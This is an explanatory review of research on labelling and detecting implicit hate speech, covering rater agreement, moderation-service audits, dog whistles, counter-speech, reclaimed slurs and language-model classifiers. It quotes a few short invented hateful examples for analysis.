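κ measures agreement between raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two raters each flag 10% of posts at random, they will agree on 82% of posts. If they instead agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a κ of 0.50 for a similar three-way choice, with averages for individual languages between 0.36 and 0.65.

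Agreement usually drops further when the hate is implicit. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label each of 10,000 Persian tweets under detailed guidelines. Agreement (κ) was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. The raters also marked the words that carried the hate, and their agreement was 0.64 for explicit hate and 0.44 for implicit hate. After the vote, 16% of the implicit tweets still needed discussion, compared with 6% of the explicit ones.

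Raters disagreed for different reasons depending on how the hate was disguised. Agreement was lowest (κ = 0.43) for tweets that relied on a cultural or historical reference, mostly because some raters recognised the allusion and others didn't. With sarcasm and figurative language (κ = 0.55), raters understood the image but disagreed about whether it expressed hatred or just criticism. Better-informed raters could resolve many of the disputes about allusions, but probably not those about sarcasm, which concern what counts as hate.

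Annotators of English data also disagree. Three crowd workers judged each tweet for ElSherief and colleagues, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets. The trained assistants who sorted the implicit tweets into six types reached a κ of 0.61 on a batch of 150 tweets and 0.55 on a later batch. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a 2021 review, describes a set of white-supremacist tweets whose raters disagreed mainly over whether a tweet was implicitly supremacist or neutral. An implicitly supremacist tweet labelled neutral enters the training data as an example of harmless speech.

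Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021) report an exception in *Deciphering Implicit Hate*. Pairs of experienced raters labelled 5,000 tweets that combined text and images, and they agreed more often on implicit hate than on explicit hate. The researchers suggest that their codebook may have explained implicit hate more fully because they expected difficulties there, and that raters couldn't always tell whether a slur was hateful or reclaimed without knowing who wrote the tweet. Initial agreement was 14% for reclaimed slurs and 15% for counter-speech. If the codebook explanation is right, some of the usual disagreement about implicit hate comes from inadequate instructions and can be fixed.

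Raters also disagree because they lack context. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) reports that raters agreed more when they saw part of a thread instead of a single comment. In *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations*, raters judged a higher proportion of texts toxic when they had the context. A rater who sees the comment about the spoons underneath a story on refugee housing has much less reason to read it as a joke about dinner guests.

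### Language models as raters

Large language models now do some of this labelling because they are cheap and can label abusive text without fatigue. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) cites studies in which models with clear instructions matched or beat the average accuracy of human raters on tasks that included hate speech. But in its own experiments, a model's hate labels changed when the prompt assigned it a different personality type. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) points to similar effects from cues about political party and location. The choice of prompt can therefore introduce the same kind of variation as the choice of human raters, and a team that uses only one prompt won't notice it.

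Models also disagree with each other. For *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four models labelled the same Bengali social media posts. Their agreement (κ) was 0.56 for sentiment, below 0.39 for hateful content and about 0 for sarcasm. The sarcasm figure may be low partly because the models chose default labels so often, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers κ. Even so, labels that don't reliably identify sarcasm are a poor basis for training a classifier to recognise ironic hate.

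Five runs of one model can't replace five people, because the runs share the same training. They may well return a 5–0 vote on a comment that would split a human panel 3–2. The soft label would then be 1, and the data would not show that people would disagree about the comment.

### Personal opinion or a written rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a team can respond to disagreement among raters. The team can use descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own opinion, or prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it.

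To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets.

| Instructions | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

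In the middle row, raters who had only a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal opinion, and the same tweets tended to divide both groups. A dataset built on a one-sentence definition therefore mostly records raters' personal opinions, even if its makers believe it applies a standard.

Descriptive annotation is useful because it records raters' opinions, which show which texts are contested and who objects to them. A platform can also use these opinions to estimate how its users would react to a decision. But a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per text, and most datasets have three to five. A team also can't tell a sincere minority view from a mistake.

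When raters follow a written rule, a disagreement means that one of them has misapplied it or that it is unclear, and the team can correct either. Tonneau and colleagues had raters repeat practice rounds until their agreement passed a set level. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it. But a rule takes work to write (Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021) and gives power to whoever writes it. High agreement also doesn't make a rule right, since raters whose guidelines never mention insinuation can agree perfectly that the comment about the spoons is fine.

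Röttger and colleagues don't discuss rewards, but a written rule looks like the better basis for a classifier that will serve as one. Training reinforces the classifier's mistakes too, so developers need to inspect high-scoring responses and decide which are errors. They can check those responses against a rule, but if the score reflects the mixed opinions of unknown raters, they can't tell whether a strange result is an error or a view that some raters held. The rule can also state that AAE is not offensive in itself, so that the reward doesn't punish a model for writing in it.

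The rule needs to cover implicit hate with plenty of examples, and people from the targeted groups should help to write and apply it, since they are the most likely to recognise the allusions. It also makes sense to keep the vote shares that remain after the team has clarified the rule. If the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, and a fifth of trained raters would say that a response breaks the rule, a classifier trained on five-person majorities would give that response a reward of about 0.94, almost as much as one that nobody objects to. A classifier trained on the vote shares as soft labels would give it 0.80, which would discourage such responses more strongly.

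## Why classifiers miss implicit hate and flag harmless speech

Even with a clear rule and careful labels, a classifier can misjudge which texts break the rule. Most classifiers receive only the text and rely heavily on single words, especially slurs, swear words and the names of groups. They therefore tend to give low scores to hateful texts that lack these words and high scores to harmless texts that contain them.

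### An audit of five commercial services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested Perspective and the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had no access to the models, so they studied only the scores the services returned.

The team began with four labelled datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly open hate, while ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames contain a lot of implicit hate. The services divide harm into different categories, so the team chose those that best fitted each dataset and used the highest score among them. Each cell shows the share of hateful texts a service missed, then the share of harmless texts it flagged.

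| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | Social Bias Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 54% / 6% | 53% / 9% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% |

This report puts OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen at about 54%, rather than the published 33.2%. The paper also reports a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and an accuracy of 70.3%, which means an overall error rate of 29.7%. When half the texts are hateful, the overall error rate is the average of the miss and false-alarm rates, so the miss rate would have to be about 54%.

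Every service missed a larger share of the hate in ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames than in HateXplain. Google missed relatively little implicit hate, but it flagged 39% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen and 50% of those in Social Bias Frames. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which its developer, Jigsaw, labelled, but it missed three-quarters of the hate in ToxiGen.

Some of these misses come from the threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so many hateful statements evidently scored higher than harmless ones but still too low to count as hate. Its false-alarm rate was only 1%, so it could have used a lower threshold on this dataset.

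The team reported results for individual groups mainly as AUC. For each group, they tested the services on a mixture of texts about that group and texts drawn at random from the whole dataset. These are the results on ToxiGen, where 0.50 is no better than chance:

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
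| Black people | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Disabled people | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Jewish people | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Latino people | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Muslims | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Google flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Most services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's also often missed hate against Asian and Latino people. The table only partly supports Hartmann and colleagues' claim that LGBTQ+ people are especially poorly protected against implicit hate, because that group has the lowest figure only for Microsoft's service.

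### What the group's name does to the score

A low AUC doesn't show which words caused the errors, so the team isolated the effect of group names by swapping them and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. They used 34 pairs of terms, such as "gay" and "straight", in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. Any difference in score within a pair must come from the swap.

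For example, the services scored "Being Muslim is fun" at 0.42 on average and "Being Christian is fun" at 0.36. The term "gay" had a much larger effect, raising scores by 0.24 on average. Swapping identity terms changed scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, which already score close to the maximum. OpenAI's scores changed least overall. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score, which may help explain why services miss hate against them.

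The swaps don't explain all the false alarms. Google's classifier flagged many harmless statements about Muslims, even though Muslim terms did not raise its scores much. The team suspects other words in those statements were responsible.

They therefore also measured how much each word contributed to the score in the texts that the services got wrong. They hid different combinations of words and recorded how the score changed. A word's average effect across these combinations is called its Shapley value. In harmless texts that the services flagged, words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" raised the score. In hateful texts that they missed, pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered it.

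Two of the researchers read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and sorted them by type. For each type, the table shows the lowest and highest share among the five services.

| Type of error | Share of the service's errors |
|---|---|
| *False alarms* | |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 9–35% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 6–27% |
| Slur in a harmless use | 5–23% |
| Counter-speech | 6–9% |
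| Reclaimed slur | 0–10% |
| *Misses* | |
| Implicit hate, including jokes and sarcasm | 19–28% |
| Hate that reads like a neutral description | 15–22% |
| Unfamiliar way of referring to the group | 8–15% |
| Hate containing positive words | 4–9% |

These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't mean that a service flags 6–9% of all counter-speech. Sorting the errors also involved judgement. The two researchers agreed only moderately (κ of about 0.6) and thought that 7–12% of the supposed misses weren't hateful.

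### Hate without offensive words

Classifiers can miss hate simply because the text contains no slur. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the filter that the streaming site Twitch offers for its live chats. The researchers sent comments from four datasets to private channels, with the relevant filters at their strictest setting. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments overall, but only 7% of those from ToxiGen and 6% of those from Latent Hatred. About 90% of the comments it missed contained no swear words.

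The researchers then took 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the group's ordinary name with a slur. AutoMod caught all 110. The slur made each comment more insulting, but AutoMod had missed the same claim about the group when it was made without a slur.

Stereotypes are harder for classifiers to detect because the reader has to supply part of the message. To understand the comment about immigrants and spoons, a reader has to infer that people count spoons when they fear theft, and that the writer expects immigrants to steal. Pleasant words can make detection even harder. In the invented comment "They're so lucky, nobody ever expects them to work", a person who knows which group "they" refers to will recognise the accusation of laziness, but "lucky" may lower a classifier's score.

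Sarcasm and metaphor are also difficult for classifiers because the literal meaning differs from the intended one. "Wonderful, another mosque, just what our village was missing" is praise if taken literally. When Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Meta's open language model, on their dataset of Persian tweets, its F1 score was 84 out of 100 on explicit hate but only 4 on sarcasm and figurative language. F1 tends to be lower for rare categories, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

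The same model scored just 2 on tweets that relied on a cultural or historical reference, which made up 48% of the implicit hate. Sarcasm leaves some traces in the wording, such as exaggeration, but these don't help when the irony depends on facts outside the text. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) also attributes failures on metaphor and sarcasm to missing background knowledge, and proposes handling context-dependent implicit hate separately from simpler kinds.

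### Coded words and new vocabulary

A dog whistle is an expression with a second meaning that only some readers know. To most people "cosmopolitan" means worldly, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles for *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023). They filled 237 hateful sentence templates with dog whistles, slurs or ordinary group names, and ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective. On average, the sentences with dog whistles scored lowest for toxicity and for identity attack.

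Surprisingly, Perspective rated sentences with slurs as less toxic on average than sentences with ordinary group names. The difference was largest for antisemitic slurs. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not recognise some slurs as names for a group, in which case those slurs would not raise the score.

Adding every coded word, or dog whistle, to a blocklist would cause many false alarms, because most of these words also have an innocent meaning that may be more common. A filter that blocked "cosmopolitan" would also block travel writing and cocktail recipes. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) provides 16,550 examples of dog whistles in context, taken from the US Congressional Record and Reddit, to help train models to distinguish the two senses.

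Coded language also changes after a classifier is trained, partly because a term loses its use once outsiders understand it. In 1988, an advertisement supporting George Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder. At first, mostly very conservative members of Congress mentioned Horton in speeches. After critics called the advertisement racist, more liberal members mentioned him too, and his name stopped working as a covert appeal.

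Internet terms seem particularly hard to keep up with. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the hidden meanings of their terms, 56% of its answers were correct for terms from mainstream politics, but only 29% for informal terms from online communities. A newer model would know more of these terms, but it would have the same problem with words invented after its training.

De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, collected 19.4 million posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront and the misogynist forum Incels. They tested how well seven language models could identify whether a word belonged to a forum's private vocabulary. The best F1 was 64 out of 100 for Stormfront and 80 for Incels. Incels users often build new words from familiar parts, which probably makes the words easier to recognise. Of 1,401 terms that an expert confirmed, 570 contained one of seven common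 parts, such as "cel".

Examples helped a model explain these words. Without context, 45% of its definitions of Incels terms were correct, but 90% were correct when the prompt included ten posts that used the term. A moderation team could therefore keep a model somewhat up to date without retraining it by collecting recent posts for its prompts, but someone first has to notice the new word. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) reports that only two earlier studies had addressed dog-whistle detection in English, and both did only small tests on new terms.

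De Kock and colleagues also point out that developers usually remove toxic text from language models' training data, which may leave the models less able to understand extremist vocabulary. A classifier built on such a model could then be worse at detecting hate.

Another approach is to describe the general ways people create coded expressions, since these should change more slowly than the expressions themselves. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, put such a description into the prompts of three recent models and tested them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Accuracy was higher than with the best earlier description by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains are small, and the test covered many kinds of disguised language, not only hate.

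### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Counter-speech often repeats the claim it rejects. Philosophers distinguish between using words to make a claim and mentioning them to talk about the claim. "Immigrants are thieves" uses the words, while "'Immigrants are thieves' is a stupid lie" mentions them. A classifier that reacts mainly to the words will treat the two sentences alike.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on hateful statements and on experts' written replies to them.

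| Classifier | Hateful statements missed | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | 37% | 20% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 33% | 21% |
| Perspective, insult | 61% | 4% |
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 78% | 24% |

HateBERT flagged 24% of the replies opposing hate and 22% of the hateful statements. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the classifier couldn't tell the two apart on this test. Perspective's insult score rarely flagged the replies, but it also missed most of the hate, since a stereotype can be stated without an insult.

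Quoted or mentioned words may affect toxicity scores less in ordinary online arguments. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examines real counter-speech, which had scored high for toxicity. When the researchers deleted the quoted passages and replaced common slurs with "person", the average scores hardly changed. Much real counter-speech seems to be rude even without those words, so its high toxicity scores may be correct.

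The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who is speaking, and classifiers usually lack that information. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities. Each judged 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. They said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. The team compared the share of "yes" answers for each post with Perspective's identity attack score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

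| Slur | Average gap if the author belongs to the group | Average gap if not |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-word (against gay men) | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word (against women) | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores are much closer to people's answers about a non-Black author than to their answers about a Black author. Every such post scored at least 0.40, including a paraphrase of song lyrics. A classifier that sees only the text can't match both sets of answers, because it gives a post the same score whoever wrote it. Suppose 10% of people want a post reported if its author is Black and 70% if the author isn't. A score of 0.4 is off by 0.3 in both cases, and any other score is further from one of the two figures.

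Knowing the author's identity wouldn't settle every case either. The participants disagreed a lot, even about posts by an imagined member of their own group. There were also few of them, and they came from AI research networks, so their answers can't represent whole communities.

Some researchers have tried to infer the author's identity from the text. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether the writer of an Italian or Spanish post was LGBTQ+, and used what it had learned in a second model trained to detect reclaimed slurs. The combination did about as well as an ordinary encoder, possibly because a short post contains too little evidence about its author.

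Filters sometimes flag text even when its wording makes a harmless purpose clear. Shukla and colleagues had a language model write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. Twitch's AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when they are clearly meant to empower.

### How much the previous message helps

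"Keep the hell out" sounds hostile, but not as a reply to "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" Yet experiments have found that showing a classifier both messages helps surprisingly little.

In *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020), two separate groups of crowd workers judged the same 250 Wikipedia comments. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The majority label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. The group that saw the context labeled nine of these toxic and four harmless.

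The team then collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them judged in context, and trained several classifiers with and without the previous comment. None did significantly better with it. Perspective's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when the team put the previous comment before the one being scored, but this could have been chance.

A shortage of relevant examples helps explain why. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments judged in context were toxic, so each test set of 2,000 contained about 30 toxic ones. If context changes about one label in twenty, the classifiers had few chances to learn how to use it, and a classifier that did learn would have gained little on such a test.

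In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) had raters judge 10,000 Civil Comments posts together with the previous post, then compared these ratings with the original ones, made without it. The toxic-or-not label stayed the same for 94.7% of posts. Adding the previous post made Perspective more accurate only on posts where seeing it had changed the share of raters calling them toxic by at least 0.2, and Perspective's errors on those posts remained large. Such posts are rare, so the benefit disappears in an average over the whole dataset.

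In this experiment, context usually made posts seem less toxic, the opposite of the result on Wikipedia. The difference may come from the mix of comments. Context can make a rude-looking comment seem less toxic or a polite-looking one seem more toxic, and almost all the Wikipedia comments looked polite.

Other results vary with the data and with how the classifier receives the context. Brook and Markov (2025) summarise several in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*. In a 2021 experiment by Menini and colleagues, raters called 18% of posts abusive without seeing the conversation and 10% when they saw it, but the classifier became less accurate when the conversation was added to its input. Three other teams raised F1 by between 2 and 6 points by adding article titles, usernames or earlier comments. Extra text can supply the missing meaning,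 but it can also surround a short post with many irrelevant words.

Context may still matter for implicit hate. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used random comments with only one previous message as context, and they acknowledge that context may matter more for sarcasm or in discussions of groups that are often attacked. When they showed workers more of the thread, the workers tended to ignore it.

For many implicit texts, the missing context is general knowledge rather than the previous message. Brook and Markov asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to write neutral background notes on each tweet in Latent Hatred. They then gave a small classifier each tweet with its notes, which were on average more than four times as long as the tweets. When they joined the two texts before converting them to numbers, F1 averaged over hateful and harmless tweets rose from 0.72 to 0.73. When they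 converted the two separately, to keep the notes from outweighing the tweet, it rose to 0.75. An older method that looks up words in a public database of everyday knowledge had already reached 0.74. Even with the notes, F1 for the hateful tweets alone was only 0.69.

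## Whether large language models detect implicit hate better

Large language models can recognise a lot of implicit hate that older classifiers miss, but how much depends heavily on the text. They do very well on short statements that spell out a stereotype, but much less well on real tweets from hate groups, where some models also flag many harmless tweets. Meta will still reportedly pass more of its human review work to language models by the end of the year, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

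### What a language model adds

Large language models mainly add background knowledge. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* gives the example "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which alludes to enslaved people thrown overboard from slave ships. The sentence names no group and contains no hostile word, so an encoder trained on a few thousand labelled posts has few cues for detecting the hate. A large language model has been trained on text about both the slave trade and bubble tea, so it can in principle connect the two.

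A general language model can also apply a policy supplied in the prompt, as guard models do, so a platform can change the policy without retraining the model.

Finally, a language model can write out what a text implies before judging it. Given the comment about immigrants and spoons, it might write "immigrants steal", which is much easier to classify than the original. This step can also cause false alarms, because a model looking for a hidden meaning may infer one the writer never intended.

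### Prompting a general model

The simplest design is zero-shot prompting, which gives the model an instruction and the text but no labelled examples. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of examples. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) gave six examples each to GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, all now old models, and tested them on samples from Latent Hatred, Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen. Half of each sample was hateful, and the team removed texts containing profanity.

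On ToxiGen, GPT-3.5 caught between 92% and 97% of the hateful statements, depending on the prompt, and flagged none of the harmless ones. The five commercial services in the 2024 audit caught only 25% to 64% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. The samples differ, and Zhang's had only 260 statements, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. GPT-3.5 may have had an advantage because its predecessor, GPT-3, wrote the statements.

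Latent Hatred was much harder. The table shows the share of hateful tweets each model missed and the share of harmless tweets it flagged, both calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Prompt: choose "A: Yes" or "B: No" | Prompt: answer, then explain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24% / 32% | 28% / 26% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 31% / 43% | 39% / 33% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.5% / 93% | 19% / 51% |

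With the first prompt, Mixtral labeled nearly every tweet hateful. Its F1 was still 0.68, not far below GPT-3.5's 0.73, because a program that flags everything scores 0.67 when half the texts are hateful. On ToxiGen, the same model with the same prompt missed 84% of the hate. Mixtral was too strict on the tweets and too lenient on ToxiGen, so moving a threshold would not have fixed the problem.

### Flagging harmless texts about sensitive subjects

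Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. One harmless text in Latent Hatred is a news headline, "vandals target black women Maryland home". The harmless statements in ToxiGen are blander, such as one about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century, and the models rarely flagged them. A group's name alone apparently did not cause most of the false alarms, which seem to occur when a harmless text mentions a group together with crime or conflict, as news reports often do.

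Newer models handle harmless sentences about groups well. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, scored positive template sentences about 125 groups with seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. For sentences without slurs, most systems gave average hate scores below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99, so its score evidently depended on the group rather than on what the sentence said about it.

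Large language models still over-flag harder texts. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label about 7,800 texts written by older language models and compared its labels with existing human ones. It labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 was 0.865, nearly equal to the 0.864 of TweetHate, a much smaller encoder fine-tuned on tweets. TweetHate had higher precision, at 0.89 compared with 0.82.

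GPT-5-mini's F1 also varied by group, from 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for those about Black people to 0.96 for those about Christians. These figures show that a fairly recent model's errors can still be mostly false positives, but they don't measure how well it detects implicit hate, because many of the texts contain open hate or swearing.

### Confidence that doesn't track accuracy

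A platform could tolerate these errors if the model's confidence showed which answers a person should review. Zhang and colleagues tried measuring that confidence in three ways: they asked the model for a percentage, repeated the question with different prompts or examples and counted how often the answers agreed, and used the probability the model assigned to its answer.

All three confidence measures stayed within a narrow range however hard the dataset was. LLaMA-2's answers nearly always agreed, which implied a confidence above 90%. That roughly matched its 92% accuracy on ToxiGen but was far too high for Latent Hatred, where it was right only about two-thirds of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a percentage, the models mostly gave 70% to 80%. This may be partly because the percentages in the prompt's examples averaged 73%.

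The probability a model assigned to its answer was the best measure for telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5 on ToxiGen, a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 96% of the time, where chance is 50%. This fell to 67% on the tweets in Latent Hatred, where a moderator would most need to know how far to trust an answer.

### Fine-tuned embeddings and staged systems

An encoder summarises a text as a list of numbers called an embedding. Fine-tuning can bring the embeddings of texts with similar implied meanings closer together, even if the texts share no words. A method called ConPrompt does this by pairing machine-generated sentences with the example sentences that prompted them. Another, AmpleHate, looks for the group a text refers to, openly or not, and adds information to the embedding about how the rest of the text relates to that group.

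A staged system decides first what kind of help a text needs. The one in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, called FAID, sorts comments into three types:

- Shallow comments, whose meaning is on the surface, go to a small encoder.
- Targeted comments allude to a particular person, place or event. A language model writes a neutral explanation, and an encoder classifies the comment and explanation together.
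- Context-dependent comments have an unclear meaning without more background. A language model infers the missing context by following written instructions, which other prompted models have revised after checking its reasoning on ten training examples.

The team compared FAID with other designs on the same test data. The table gives accuracy, then F1 for the hateful class, both in per cent. The first dataset appears in the paper as "LHd", presumably Latent Hatred, and the third is Chinese. The DuPL system uses a language model to find possibly hateful elements in a comment and generate arguments about each one.

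| System | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Frames | State_ToxiCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (encoder) | 62.9 / 63.4 | 68.1 / 68.0 | 56.6 / 56.6 |
| ConPrompt (encoder) | 59.5 / 58.5 | 67.7 / 66.1 | 63.1 / 61.7 |
| AmpleHate (encoder) | 66.7 / 69.7 | 74.7 / 75.6 | 73.6 / 81.2 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 64.5 / 66.1 | 75.4 / 76.0 | 71.9 / 72.3 |
| DuPL | 66.9 / 74.0 | 79.6 / 81.3 | 74.0 / 80.8 |
| FAID | 69.6 / 71.5 | 82.3 / 82.4 | 74.7 / 73.0 |

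GPT-4 on its own did about as well as AmpleHate on Social Bias Frames and slightly worse on the other two datasets. The encoders had only 800 labelled examples per dataset, a small fraction of what Latent Hatred offers, so they might have done better with more data. FAID, which puts GPT-4 inside a staged system, raised accuracy by 5 points on Latent Hatred and 7 on Social Bias Frames. But it also trains one of its encoders on the test comments, using its own predictions as labels, an advantage that a platform judging each post as it arrives wouldn't have.

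Better sorting would add little. When people rather than the program sorted the comments, accuracy on Latent Hatred rose only from 69.6% to 70.1%. On that dataset, FAID did worst on the shallow comments, which are supposed to be easy, with an accuracy of 63.7%. Sending the shallow comments to the language model as well raised the figure to 71.0%, but each comment took seconds or longer instead of a few hundredths of a second. So the main benefit of treating shallow comments separately is speed. On Social Bias Frames, FAID averaged 1.8 seconds per comment, compared with 6.4 for DuPL.

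Using a newer language model didn't help either. When Gemini 2.5 replaced GPT-4, FAID's accuracy on Latent Hatred was 61.5%, about the same as with the much smaller Llama 3 8B. One possible reason is that the prompts suited GPT-4 better.

Some errors would occur with any of these designs. FAID classified "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" as harmless. The sentence is labeled hateful because it mocks the persecution of a minority, but the same words could appear in a summer camp's brochure. Historical knowledge doesn't help a model classify it correctly unless the input also shows whom the writer is addressing.

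### Languages other than English

On the Chinese data, GPT-4's F1 was 9 points below AmpleHate's, so prompting showed no advantage. Becker and colleagues summarise other research showing that prompted multilingual models also often lag behind fine-tuned encoders on real-world data, and that performance on slang and implicit hate remains weak in Southeast Asian languages.

Fine-tuned encoders can do worse on new text. Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained BanglaBERT, an encoder for Bangla, on existing datasets in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Its F1 was 91.4% on those datasets, but 75.3% on about 200 newly collected posts and 63.4% on the implicit hate among them. Emoji carried part of the meaning, and removing them lowered F1 from 75% to 63%. The exact figures are uncertain with so few posts, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

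### Training the classifier by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also train the classifier itself. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how they did this at Meta. The prompt contains the platform's policy and the content to review. The model writes out its reasoning, then a label, and is rewarded if the label matches an expert's.

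For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose one of four answers has the right label and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

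This arithmetic may help explain why, in the team's experiments, training on 61 examples worked as well as training on all 677. The team chose the 61 by asking a model about each example six times and keeping those on which it gave inconsistent answers. More generally, a few hundred examples often did as much for a model trained by reinforcement learning as tens of thousands did for one trained by ordinary fine-tuning. That matters for implicit hate because expert labels are slow and expensive to get.

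When the team rewarded only the label, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it often stated a label with hardly any reasoning. They therefore added rewards for the required format, for a suitable length and for reasoning that another model or a person judged faithful to the policy. On one task, the F1 of Qwen3 8B, an open model, rose from 0.49 with rewards for the label and format to 0.61 with all four. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

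The trained models also showed a new form of the confidence problem. By the time a model writes its label, its reasoning has usually reached a conclusion, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1. The team first tried sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the results. If four of them give a probability of violation of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.02, the average is 0.74, which reflects an uncertainty that doesn't appear in any single answer. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision by up to 0.05, with little benefit beyond four samples.

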